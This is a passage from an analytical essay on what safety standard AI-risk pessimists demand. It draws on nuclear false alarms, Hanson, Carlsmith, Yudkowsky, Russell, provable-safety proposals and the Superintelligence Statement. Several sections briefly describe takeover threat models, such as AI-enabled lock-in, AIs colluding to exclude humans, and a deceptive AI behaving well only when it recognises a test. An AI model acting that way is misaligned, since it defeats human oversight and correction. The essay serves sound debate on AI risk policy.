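Both men gave up on preventing every failure and asked instead that people be able to recover. This is close to what optimists recommend for AI. But Popper made one exception to his tolerance of mistakes. He held that no majority, however large, has the right to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss their government, and he rejected even a benevolent dictator. A pessimist can accept all of this, because they think a superintelligence that took control would be the kind of mistake that prevents people from correcting any others.

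### The false alarm of November 1979

Nuclear command is a hard test for recoverability, because nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a huge Soviet attack because a simulation meant for testing had got onto the live display. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, explained the error to President Jimmy Carter in a memo preserved in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

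NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The early-warning satellites and radars were working normally and showed none. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received the sensor data directly and did not have to rely on the display. Within a minute they noticed contradictions. Duty officers held an emergency conference, one level below the one that would have included the president, and in less than six minutes they concluded that the attack wasn't real. *November 9, 1979*, an entry on an Air Force history site, says this took eight minutes.

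Brown told Carter that "the system corrects errors" before they can build up dangerously. This is Madison's method applied to machines, because the satellites and radars didn't depend on the computer that had failed, and people in several places were able to contradict it.

The margin was still thin. Brown wrote that nobody had ordered nuclear forces to a higher state of alert, but according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary warning of a massive attack, and at least ten fighters took off. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a story that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told a colleague. He was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned that the other warning systems showed nothing. The president would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate.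 The story is second-hand, and its missile counts don't match Brown's.

Brown also assured Carter that a new rule about connecting test computers had eliminated the chance of a repeat. Seven months later NORAD's computers produced more false alerts, and bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a faulty 46-cent chip. This time Brown warned that an unrelated malfunction might cause another alert, but still saw "no chance" of an irretrievable step, because people would check the sensors. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the Archive summarises, thought officials were too confident. If the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, jumpier officers might have launched bombers or done something worse.

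Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter after the first alarm that there should be "no errors in such matters". This is very nearly the no-failure-route standard, which his own nuclear forces didn't meet. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced among American ships and aircraft. Its captain thought a war had started, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive's 2022 account, a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, which delayed the captain. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, saw that the Americans were only signalling, called the captain back and calmed him down. Good design deserves rather little of the credit for this outcome, though it deserves much of the credit for the one in 1979.

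These episodes are stronger evidence than any bridge for premise 2, that nothing meets the no-failure-route standard. They give much less support to premise 4, that people are right to accept what fails it. People have lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years, but that doesn't prove they were right to accept them. Their survival is also weak evidence, because far fewer people would be left to consider the question after a full nuclear war. Campaigners for nuclear disarmament accept government in general but reject premise 4 for its nuclear weapons.

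### Descendants with other values

The economist Robin Hanson (2023), in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, extended the comparison from rulers to future generations. He argued that human values have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at about the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now, so people could live to see younger and more powerful humans whose values they reject. Nobody can assure us that those humans will behave well. Hanson therefore thinks anyone who demands such an assurance about AI should, by the same reasoning, demand it about nearly every large change. He fears that voters who saw each change coming would keep rejecting them until progress stopped.

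In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson added that AIs are our descendants too, because their makers give them human traits such as laughter, friendship and respect for law. He compared halting AI to banning people from leaving Earth on the grounds that those in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might kill them.

Hanson is right that no generation has ever had a guarantee about the values of the next. But one reader of his blog post remarked that "all humans die" seems an important difference between the two futures, and that Hanson had hardly emphasized it. Hanson did write that humans might retire on their investments, but that a single AI which suddenly outgrew everyone else would be less likely to respect the property of these "obsolete humans". He considers that scenario very improbable, so his disagreement with pessimists, like Ball's with Tegmark,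 is largely about how likely the catastrophe is.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted Hanson's forecast for the sake of argument and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. If human values, left alone, would drift until the future contained nothing that people today would value, even after careful reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to take more care over human change too. The loss would be just as great even though humans had caused it. Carlsmith tested this argument on the case of Aristotle, who defended slavery. If good arguments would have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then abolition was no loss by his own standards. Hanson can't easily defend cultural change this way, because he doesn't think reasoning has driven most of it.

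Carlsmith was uneasy about how much control his own reply might justify. In the next essay of his series, *An even deeper atheism*, he argued that if AIs fail the demand for exactly the right values, so do most other people, and so does one's own future self, who might read a book or fall in love and change slightly. He concluded that people rely partly on shared norms and partly on checks and balances, and have never relied on identical values. Because of the checks and balances, they don't have to find out what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. This concedes a good deal to the optimists, since a demand for perfect agreement would disqualify every possible successor.

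Hanson has since come to share the worry about human change behind Carlsmith's reply, but he does not accept the call for more control. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he suggests that modern cultures may be drifting in harmful directions because they have become too alike and face too little competition. He cites falling fertility as one sign. He would still let digital minds change their values about as much as humans would have changed theirs without digital minds. He expects digital minds to face stronger competition, which might correct the drift, and he worries that strict human control over them would prolong it.

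### Why rulers may be a poor guide to AI

Dictators have weaknesses that a superintelligence might not have, such as mortality. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor was denouncing him. But death is not always a reliable safeguard, because a regime can outlive its founder, as in North Korea, where the Kim family has ruled since 1948.

Dictators also need other people to carry out their orders. Nicolae Ceaușescu had led Romania for 24 years when the army changed sides in December 1989, and he fell within days. *AGI and Lock-in*, an analysis of how advanced AI could make institutions permanent, explains why this safeguard might disappear. Today an institution can delegate only to humans, whose goals often differ from its own. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could take over every task an institution needs to survive.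 A human dictator would then no longer need the army's consent, so the danger doesn't depend on an AI having aims of its own.

Finally, a dictator is about as clever as his subjects, and plotters can outwit him. Carlsmith notes that if AIs were vastly more powerful than humans, people might have nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves. Rivalry among the AIs might not help, because they could make deals with one another that left humans out.

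One of Carlsmith's readers objected that new agents with different values aren't harmful just because they dilute everyone else's power. Population growth also dilutes each person's power, yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. The reader granted that this argument could fail if AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

Optimists can also say that AI is in some ways easier to check than a human ruler, because developers can copy a system, run it through thousands of tests and retrain it. Hanson relied on this point in 2023 when he wrote that people monitor and test AI agents "frequently and in great detail". The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that close testing does not ensure control, even over systems well short of superintelligence.

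### Trusting a good person with everything

A 2018 remark by Yudkowsky, the most prominent pessimist, fits awkwardly with this contrast between rulers and AI. He called Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, two researchers on AI risk, "reasonably aligned". He said he would more or less accept somebody giving them "the keys to the universe", because he expected them to return the keys later.

A person with the keys to the universe would need no army and might find a way not to die. Yudkowsky was still ready to trust these two men, based on his judgement of their characters and without proof. He evidently didn't hold people to the no-failure-route standard, and the 50 per cent threshold he has named for AI falls far short of it too. The remark also suggests that he sees values as the main difference between a human ruler and an AI, and that the ruler's mortality and dependence on others matter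 less to him.

Madison would have said that Yudkowsky was relying on the two men to be angels. Popper would have refused too, because nobody could make them return the keys if they changed their minds. The usual objection is that power corrupts, as Lord Acton wrote in an 1887 letter, according to Edge's *Power Tends To Corrupt, And Absolute Power Corrupts Absolutely*. Yudkowsky had proposed an evolutionary explanation about a decade before his remark. Ancestors who used power to favour themselves and their children left more offspring, so people inherited the tendency. On that theory, even a carefully chosen person might become corrupt after receiving the keys.

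Theorists disagree about whether power itself corrupts people. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* introduces the dispute with the career of the Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Ruthless people may simply be better at gaining power, in which case it would be fairly safe to choose someone who had never sought it. Hereditary monarchs provide a rough test because they got power by birth, and enough of them were cruel to suggest that ambition isn't the whole explanation. But the test is far from clean, because they also grew up expecting to rule.

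Yudkowsky argues that power corrupts people because their ancestors gained offspring by abusing it. An AI has no such ancestors, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, although an AI trained on human writing might imitate the abuse. Pessimists worry more that an AI might lack good values from the start.

### Power that people can take back, and power they can't

If people can divide power among AI systems and withdraw it when something goes wrong, then governments are a fair precedent for accepting AI without a worst-case guarantee. Americans ratified the Constitution without proof that no president would ever abuse the office, and it would be odd to ask more of an AI system that people could remove as easily as a president. Developers could have several systems check one another's work and leave decisions such as the use of weapons to humans.

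The checks would have to be independent, as the satellites and radars were in 1979. Suppose three AI systems review every risky action and each misses one dangerous action in a hundred. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only one in a million. But if half of each system's mistakes come from a flaw they share because of similar training, all three miss about one in 200. Three systems from one laboratory may therefore give much less protection than three independent ones. Madison wanted the branches of government to have as little say as possible in choosing one another's members, partly for this kind of reason.

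If people can't take power back from an AI, the precedent of human government favours the pessimists. A superintelligence that nobody could dismiss would be a power independent of society, and Madison thought such a power a precarious protection even when a king held it. Popper would have rejected it whatever its intentions. The fact that all governments make mistakes doesn't answer this objection, because Madison and Popper accepted mistakes on the condition that people could later correct them.

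Even so, a rule against irrevocable power is less strict than the standard that allows no route to failure. Every democracy has some chance of falling to a coup that nobody reverses, and Popper still thought democracy worth dying for. He opposed deliberately giving anyone permanent power, but he accepted institutions from which somebody might seize it. A pessimist who takes the same position about AI still has to set a risk ceiling, the largest chance of permanent takeover that would be acceptable.

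## What standard pessimists ask for

According to premise 1, pessimists demand that AI have no possible path to catastrophe. Yudkowsky explicitly rejected that demand in 2022. Others come closer to making it. In January 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named a tiny risk of extinction that people might accept, but the same month he told a German newspaper that the acceptable risk was probably zero.

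### Better than even odds

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated his standard in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. Before the list, he wrote that he was not asking for provable alignment or absolute certainty that an AI won't kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one very large and useful task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He wrote that anyone who thought he wanted more than this "has failed at reading comprehension". MIRI later published an edited version of the list with this passage unchanged.

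Fifty percent sounds reckless unless it is compared with what Yudkowsky expected otherwise. He thought that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to, and one of them would eventually do it. He therefore thought the first developer had to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", a step big enough to stop everyone else from building a deadly one. His usual example was burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, which he didn't advocate but used to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be. He compared a harmless AI that couldn't do anything on that scale to a sponge, which is also harmless but no use for this purpose.

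Someone who expects near-certain extinction gains a great deal from even odds of survival. So Yudkowsky was applying a risk-benefit test, which was very lenient because he thought the alternative was so bad.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, adopted the same definition in 2022 and pointed out that it doesn't involve certainty or proof. He doubted that anyone could prove much about the AI systems that matter, and he called it a common misconception that proofs had been a key part of MIRI's strategy. Like Bailey, he rejected the precautionary principle, and he complained that people who talk about "safety" often endorse it "or other such nonsense", by which he meant never taking a risk even when the benefits clearly outweigh it.

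Soares was content with 50 percent because of an analogy from computer science. A randomised procedure that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 51 percent of the time is barely better than a coin flip. But the majority answer from 1,001 runs is right about 74 percent of the time, and from 13,500 runs about 99 percent. Soares thought alignment would be a bit like this. Getting from certain death to slightly better than even odds would be most of the work, and improving the odds further would be comparatively easy. Yudkowsky guessed that a team that had got that far could bring the risk below 5 percent "with only slightly more effort".

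The comparison is loose. Repetition helps the procedure because its errors are independent and do no harm, whereas nobody can take a majority vote among 1,001 superintelligences if a single bad one kills everyone. The uncertainty might also come from something that developers can't influence. One of Soares's readers imagined a training process that starts from a random number, where half of the possible numbers produce an AI that preserves humanity and half produce one that preserves nobody. Its developers would have even odds and no obvious way to improve them. Soares's claim is still a plausible guess, because people who understood an AI well enough to know that its odds were even would probably know something about what determined them.

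Another reader was appalled that anyone might release an AI with a 25 percent chance of killing a billion people. The definition is far looser than other industries' safety standards. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A sufficiently useful AGI with that risk would easily pass Yudkowsky's test.

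MIRI's leaders have since made demands that sound much stricter. In a March 2023 article in Time, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. In their 2025 book, he and Soares suggested that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Soares was still pressing for immediate action in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026).

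The same risk-benefit test can produce both the 50 percent standard and the call for a moratorium, so an optimist who sees both shouldn't conclude that the standard was insincere. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people couldn't simply decide not to build AGI, so he compared a 50 percent gamble with near-certain death. If governments can stop everyone, the alternative to the gamble is staying alive, and the gamble looks terrible. His Time essay did not name a probability at which the moratorium could end, though, so readers don't know what odds he would accept in that case.

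### One in 100 million a year

Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, derives a limit on acceptable AI risk from nuclear power. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) reports his argument that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, then an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell concluded that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

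That multiple doesn't match the estimates of AI risk cited in the same interview, which run from 10 to 25 percent. Ten percent is ten million times one in 100 million, and 100 million times one in a billion. Russell's multiple would fit a risk of 0.1 percent. *Germansplaining*, a column in The New World about a talk he gave in Munich in January 2026, gives the correct multiple for its figures. It compares a limit of one in 100 million with the one in ten that some chief executives acknowledge, and reports that AI is "off by a factor of 10m".

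Both versions have a second problem. The nuclear limit is a chance per year, while "one in ten" is usually a guess about whether AI will ever cause extinction. A fair comparison needs an estimate for a fixed period. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen 2026). Spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, which is one million to ten million times Russell's ceiling. Spread over a century, it is about 0.1 percent a year, which matches the multiple Russell stated. He may have had a century in mind, but he doesn't say so in the interview.

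His starting point varies too. The column gives the accepted chance of a meltdown as one in a million per year, and Tegmark's figure was one in 10,000. Tightening Tegmark's figure by the same factor of 10 to 100 would put the ceiling for extinction between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. Hubinger's estimate would still exceed that ceiling at least a thousandfold. Someone who believes the estimate can therefore oppose superintelligence without requiring that it have no route to failure, because the risk exceeds every ceiling that regulators apply to anything else.

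Russell's ceiling is strict but allows some risk. With eight billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance of extinction amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. A limit scaled to the number of deaths would be much stricter, since extinction would kill vastly more than 100 times as many people as a meltdown.

Showing that a system meets the ceiling is harder. As with the imaginary dam, observation alone would take far too long. The evidence would have to come from understanding how the system works, and Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a webinar by Russell, concedes that nobody understands large language models well enough to calculate such a risk. Russell describes the companies as arguing that they can't comply with any requirement on risk, so nobody may impose one. He compared them to an aviation industry that breeds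 giant birds to carry passengers and tells the regulator it can't guarantee anything because it doesn't know how the birds work.

The bird example is a fair reply to a company that wants no limit. But because Russell also puts the burden of proof on developers, a limit that nobody can yet measure has, for now, the same effect as a limit of zero. He doesn't intend this to be permanent. He told Whitworth that, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks people can make superintelligence safe, by a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" that companies aren't following.

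Russell does sometimes ask for zero risk. In an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he said that rules are effective only if complying with them reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction this level would probably be "null" (zero). The interviewer objected that people accept some risk from weapons that could destroy whole nations. Russell conceded this, but answered that governments at least try hard to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, while companies spread AI as fast as they can. That is a good complaint, but it doesn't justify a standard of zero. He told Whitworth that superintelligence is like a plane that takes off with the whole world on board and never lands, and that nobody should board it "unless we are absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". He had likewise told the US Senate, in *Written Statement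 of Stuart Russell* (2023), that people do not know how to ensure "with absolute certainty" that AGI remains safe.

An optimist can quote these lines accurately, but Russell asks for less when he discusses rules that a government could write. He told the Senate that "safe" was too general and ill-defined to serve as a requirement, and asked for proof that systems would not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. He added that a system could meet all these requirements and still do harm. In the webinar, he let the number of violations tolerated depend on the harm, so that an AI might be allowed to impersonate a human once a month.

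Other proposals from 2025 mostly don't specify the number. Tegmark urged companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they would lose control of a superintelligence. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who later recalled that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of its destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommended wide safety margins and urged governments to err on the side of caution. But they asked for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and warned that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

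### Proof and what it would rest on

Some pessimists want a mathematical guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to get AGI that people can be sure of controlling. Even an AI far cleverer than its makers can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that the program is safe, then use a simple, reliable checker to verify the proof. Chips would not run any powerful program that lacked such a proof.

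They illustrate this with a terrorist group that wants an AGI to design a deadly virus. The design program would reject any molecule it couldn't prove harmless to humans, and the machine that makes DNA and the drones meant to spread the virus would each require their own proof. They compare this to drug regulation, except that the hardware would enforce it automatically.

A year later Tegmark and Omohundro joined Russell and others in a broader proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that, according to the model, the AI stays within the specification. For the imaginary dam, the model would cover the water, the sensors and the gates, and the specification would set a maximum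 flow downstream.

The verifier may replace a proof with an upper limit on the probability that the AI violates the specification, or with an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing. If the model of the dam includes the chance that all three sensors fail together, the verifier can report a risk of about two in ten million a year, whereas a proof would have to assume that they never do. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also cite bridges as an example to follow. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, they write, and better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. That example would be an odd choice if they were demanding that nothing ever fail. Despite the word "guaranteed" in its title, their paper proposes a limit on risk with a high standard of evidence.

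Pessimists set the standard high because they don't trust tests. OpenAI had people examine ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A deceptive AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the model, however, and the model has to include every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. Engineers might manage that for a dam, but an AI that talks to millions of people affects the world through what those people then do, and nobody has a mathematical model of that. "Harm" is also hard to define formally. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using several specifications at once and a model that errs towards overstating the possible effects.

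Andrew Dickson made the main case against the approach in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world precisely enough for a proof to guarantee more than a rough approximation of it for a short time. The virus example is open to this objection, because proving a new molecule harmless would require a reliable model of the human body, which biologists are far from having.

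In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct, and they wanted humans to keep control of the specification. AI has since made proofs far easier to produce, as Anthropic's work on 123 libraries showed, but the specification and the world model are still hard. Narrow guarantees, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, now look quite achievable, but a proof that an AI will not cause human extinction does not.

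### Impossible assurances and nets with holes

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that even if somebody built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. He quoted Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, who doubted that a provably safe design could run on any realistic computer. Goertzel added that the relevance of a proof based on current physics "might go out the window when physics next gets revised".

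Yampolskiy fully accepts premise 2. He says that no complex system is perfectly safe and that a superintelligence would need to be, so people should not build one. The optimists agree with him that bridges and software are not perfectly safe, but they draw the opposite conclusion.

His argument is stronger for a machine that has to stay safe forever than for a bridge with a planned life of 50 or 100 years. A constant risk of 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of disaster within a century. Even at Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million a year, the chance reaches 63 percent after 100 million years. But people face risks like that anyway, from asteroids for example, and the risk from an AI need not stay constant if people keep learning how to reduce it. The lack of a proof is also weak evidence about the size of a danger, as the record of bridges shows.

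Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously but reasons in almost the opposite way. In 2023 he argued that humanity had a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding a takeover even if hardly anyone else started working on the problem and researchers had no surprising insights. He listed measures that might be enough with some luck. Developers could train "watchdog" AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, have testers attack each system as hard as they can, and train systems on their own internal states to discourage dishonesty. If this produced trustworthy AIs of roughly human ability, they might come to outnumber the untrustworthy ones and do much of the safety research.

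Karnofsky admitted at the start that it would be easy to name ways each measure could fail, but he didn't think that settled the matter. A bednet with gaping holes may still help, and the person sleeping under it may not get malaria. He wrote that successful projects, including the eradication of smallpox, often look like "dumpster fires" from close up.

He considered three main objections, among them that AI might quickly become far more capable than its supervisors, and judged each less than 50 percent likely to be right. Together they could still make failure likely. If each had a 40 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, and any one of them were enough to ruin the plan, the plan would have about a 22 percent chance of surviving all three, which is still consistent with his claim of more than 10 percent. He also took comfort from the fact that the leading models of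 the time had received little training based on the outcomes of long tasks, because he thought such training could teach an AI to deceive. He guessed that companies would do more of it, and they have, so this part of his case is out of date.

So Karnofsky would work on a plan that might well fail. He doesn't say anyone should be content with a 10 percent chance of survival, or that such a plan would justify building superintelligence if waiting were possible.

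### Rejecting every plan for some flaw

An optimist can grant that Yudkowsky would accept a 50 percent risk but argue that this makes no practical difference, because he says he doesn't demand certainty and still rejects every proposal once he thinks of a way it could fail. He himself says that many clever-sounding proposals "fall apart" as soon as someone asks how to use them on an AI powerful enough to burn all the GPUs.

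Critics can reasonably ask whether a method works on the kind of system that matters, much as an inspector might ask whether a dam's sensors can measure a flood as well as an ordinary day's flow. A critic who points out that they can't isn't demanding perfection.

The reply has more force elsewhere in the list. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only once AI becomes dangerously intelligent. He writes that to prepare for them, researchers would have to predict every one that matters, reproduce it in a weaker system and find a solution that still works later. If there were 20 such problems and researchers had a 95 percent chance of solving each, they would solve all of them only about 36 percent of the time. To reach even odds, they would need nearly 97 percent on each. A pessimist who would accept even odds overall can therefore look like a perfectionist, because those odds can require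 near-perfection on each problem.

The calculation assumes that a single unsolved problem is fatal. Karnofsky assumes instead that safety measures overlap, so one may catch what another misses. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives a reason to side with Yudkowsky if the AI is searching for gaps in those measures, but not if failures are accidental. Neither can settle this by studying existing systems, because they disagree about systems that don't exist yet.

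The optimist's complaint is most serious when it concerns evidence. Yudkowsky argues that good behaviour in a weak AI doesn't show that a powerful one will behave well, and he doesn't ask for a proof, so it is hard to see what evidence from a developer would satisfy him. His answer is that developers need understanding, which he illustrates by imagining a textbook sent back from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. He thinks people could use it to build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. This is a coherent thing to want, but he says little about how anybody would recognise the right textbook without first building what it describes.

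One way to find out whether a critic holds the no-failure-route standard is to ask for the probability of the failure they describe. Someone who says one in a million and still refuses to accept the risk holds that standard. Yudkowsky says failure is nearly certain, so his refusal comes from his estimate of the danger, and an optimist has to dispute that estimate. Premise 1 is a caricature of his position and Soares's. It also misdescribes Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept a standard that limits the probability of failure.

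Premise 1 is accurate about Yampolskiy, and about Russell when he asks for zero risk or absolute certainty, but elsewhere Russell proposes a ceiling on risk instead. Tegmark and Omohundro came close to the premise in 2023, when they insisted on proof. However, a proof that rests on assumptions still leaves some risk, and both later co-authored a paper in which a probability limit is enough. An optimist could make premise 1 fit most of these writers by saying that they require evidence of safety that no developer can currently supply.

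## When a standard that cannot be met amounts to a ban

Whether a requirement nobody can meet amounts to a ban, as premise 3 claims, depends on why nobody can meet it and how long that is likely to last. Suppose an inspector lets the company with the imaginary dam software switch it on only if it cannot possibly cause a flood. No engineer can achieve that, so the rule amounts to a ban. If the inspector instead requires good evidence that the risk is below one in a million a year, and nobody has yet studied how often the sensors fail together, the company can't comply today, but a few years of tests might show whether the risk is that low. The inspector might also require a fourth sensor that costs ten million dollars. A large dam can afford one, but a small dam probably can't, so the rule would effectively ban the software there.

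Laws also differ in whether and how they allow a prohibited activity to become legal. A permanent ban never does. A conditional prohibition ends when a stated condition is met. A licensing system makes the activity illegal by default but allows anyone who satisfies the regulator to go ahead. In the United States, for example, no one may sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it. Because the FDA approves about fifty new drugs a year, people don't call this a ban on medicine. If it approved none for twenty years, they would call it a ban, even though the wording of the law had not changed.

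Some conditions are also easier to satisfy than others. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until a law protects the public from the dangers of AI. Congress could end that moratorium by passing such a law, but passing a law would not satisfy a condition that requires scientists to know how to control a superintelligence.

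### "You should say that"

In *Reframing the burden of proof* (April 2023), Akash Wasil objected to an assumption he saw among people who test AI models, that a model is safe unless testers find evidence that it is dangerous. He wanted companies to give a government body evidence of safety instead, as drug makers do. He argued that a model might hide its dangerous traits from testers, and that companies have more money and expertise than outside auditors. He described the standard he wanted as safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", the phrase from the pause letter.

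One reader answered, "If you think that AI development should be banned, you should say that." Wasil replied that his proposal seemed quite different from a ban. The reader said that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so a government that took the rule literally would stop all AI development. If the government took it loosely, development would continue, but the rule might have little to do with safety. Companies might have to submit 6,000 pages of "proof", which would favour those with large compliance departments, or prove something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur. The reader thought the rule would make sense if people already knew that some kinds of model were safe and wanted developers to show that they were building one of those.

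This was a good reply, because Wasil himself had written that researchers had no concrete answers yet about what evidence would be enough. His example of evidence that might be enough was developers fully or nearly fully understanding how a model makes decisions, which nobody could do then or can do now. Taken literally, his rule would have stopped new models for years.

But regulators can choose a standard between the literal rule and paperwork. Criminal courts, for example, require proof beyond a reasonable doubt but not mathematical proof. Another reader suggested the phrase "burden of evidence" for this reason, and expected a company to report that it had attacked its own model with a certain amount of effort and found no problems. That is close to the practice Wasil was complaining about, except that the company would do the testing.

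A third reader quoted Evan Hubinger's worry that checking a model for deception might be harder than training an honest one, because a deceptive model would try to avoid detection. A company could then have a safe model but be unable to show that it is safe. Wasil answered that regulators should also accept evidence about how the company trained the model. He and several co-authors later gave the idea a more usable form in *Affirmative safety* (2024), in which developers have to show that they keep risks below a threshold. Whether this requirement amounts to a ban depends on where the threshold is set and what evidence the regulator accepts.

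### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports it and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

Supporters of the proposed prohibition disagreed about whether it was a ban. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quoted Stuart Russell as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same release, Max Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it". Tegmark's description fits the text better, because the text calls for a conditional prohibition. The signers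 did not specify how small the risk must be before scientists can call the project safe.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, reports that Dean Ball called it counterproductive and silly. Ball thought that any concrete version would need a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which few people would gladly accept. He objected most to the condition for lifting the ban. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signers had said people should never build superintelligence, but "until proven safe" worried him because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it.

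Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised. He had imagined that the drafters added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz agreed and suspected that Ball would also have objected to a plain "never".

Ball's preference is less odd than it sounds, because if a ban can end, somebody has to decide which experiments researchers may run to end it. Whoever decides has power over a large part of AI research. Drug law deals with this by letting companies test unapproved drugs on volunteers. The Statement has no such provision, and it is hard to say what a small trial of a superintelligence would be. But "until proven safe" was Ball's phrase. The signers asked for scientific consensus, which doctors and engineers routinely reach without proof.

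Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to implement. He was right, since an inspector can see a child in a factory but can't tell how capable a half-trained model will become. But his reply doesn't address Tegmark's point, which was only that people can reasonably demand something before working out its details.

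Mowshowitz rejected the no-failure-route standard. He wanted the risk that everyone dies, or that humanity loses control of the future, to be very low before anyone builds superintelligence: "Not zero, but far lower than it is now or will be soon." He doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thought people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level because never building one would also have major downsides. He took the Statement to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. Its loudest critics didn't expect one for years, he added, so by their own forecasts the ban would hardly slow AI in the meantime. That argument is getting weaker as development speeds up. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast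 as the year before, even though its chief executive had called for a slowdown.

One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to mobile phones, had ever met those two criteria, and suspected an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. Few inventions had a scientific consensus behind them beforehand, but at least one large experiment did. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A safety review pointed out that cosmic rays had caused collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Physicists broadly accepted this argument, but there is no comparable natural record for superintelligence.

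### How much AI a ban on superintelligence would stop

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Read literally, the Statement would not restrict medical imaging software or today's chatbots. But nobody knows in advance which training run will produce something dangerous, so a cautious regulator has to set the limit well below superintelligence.

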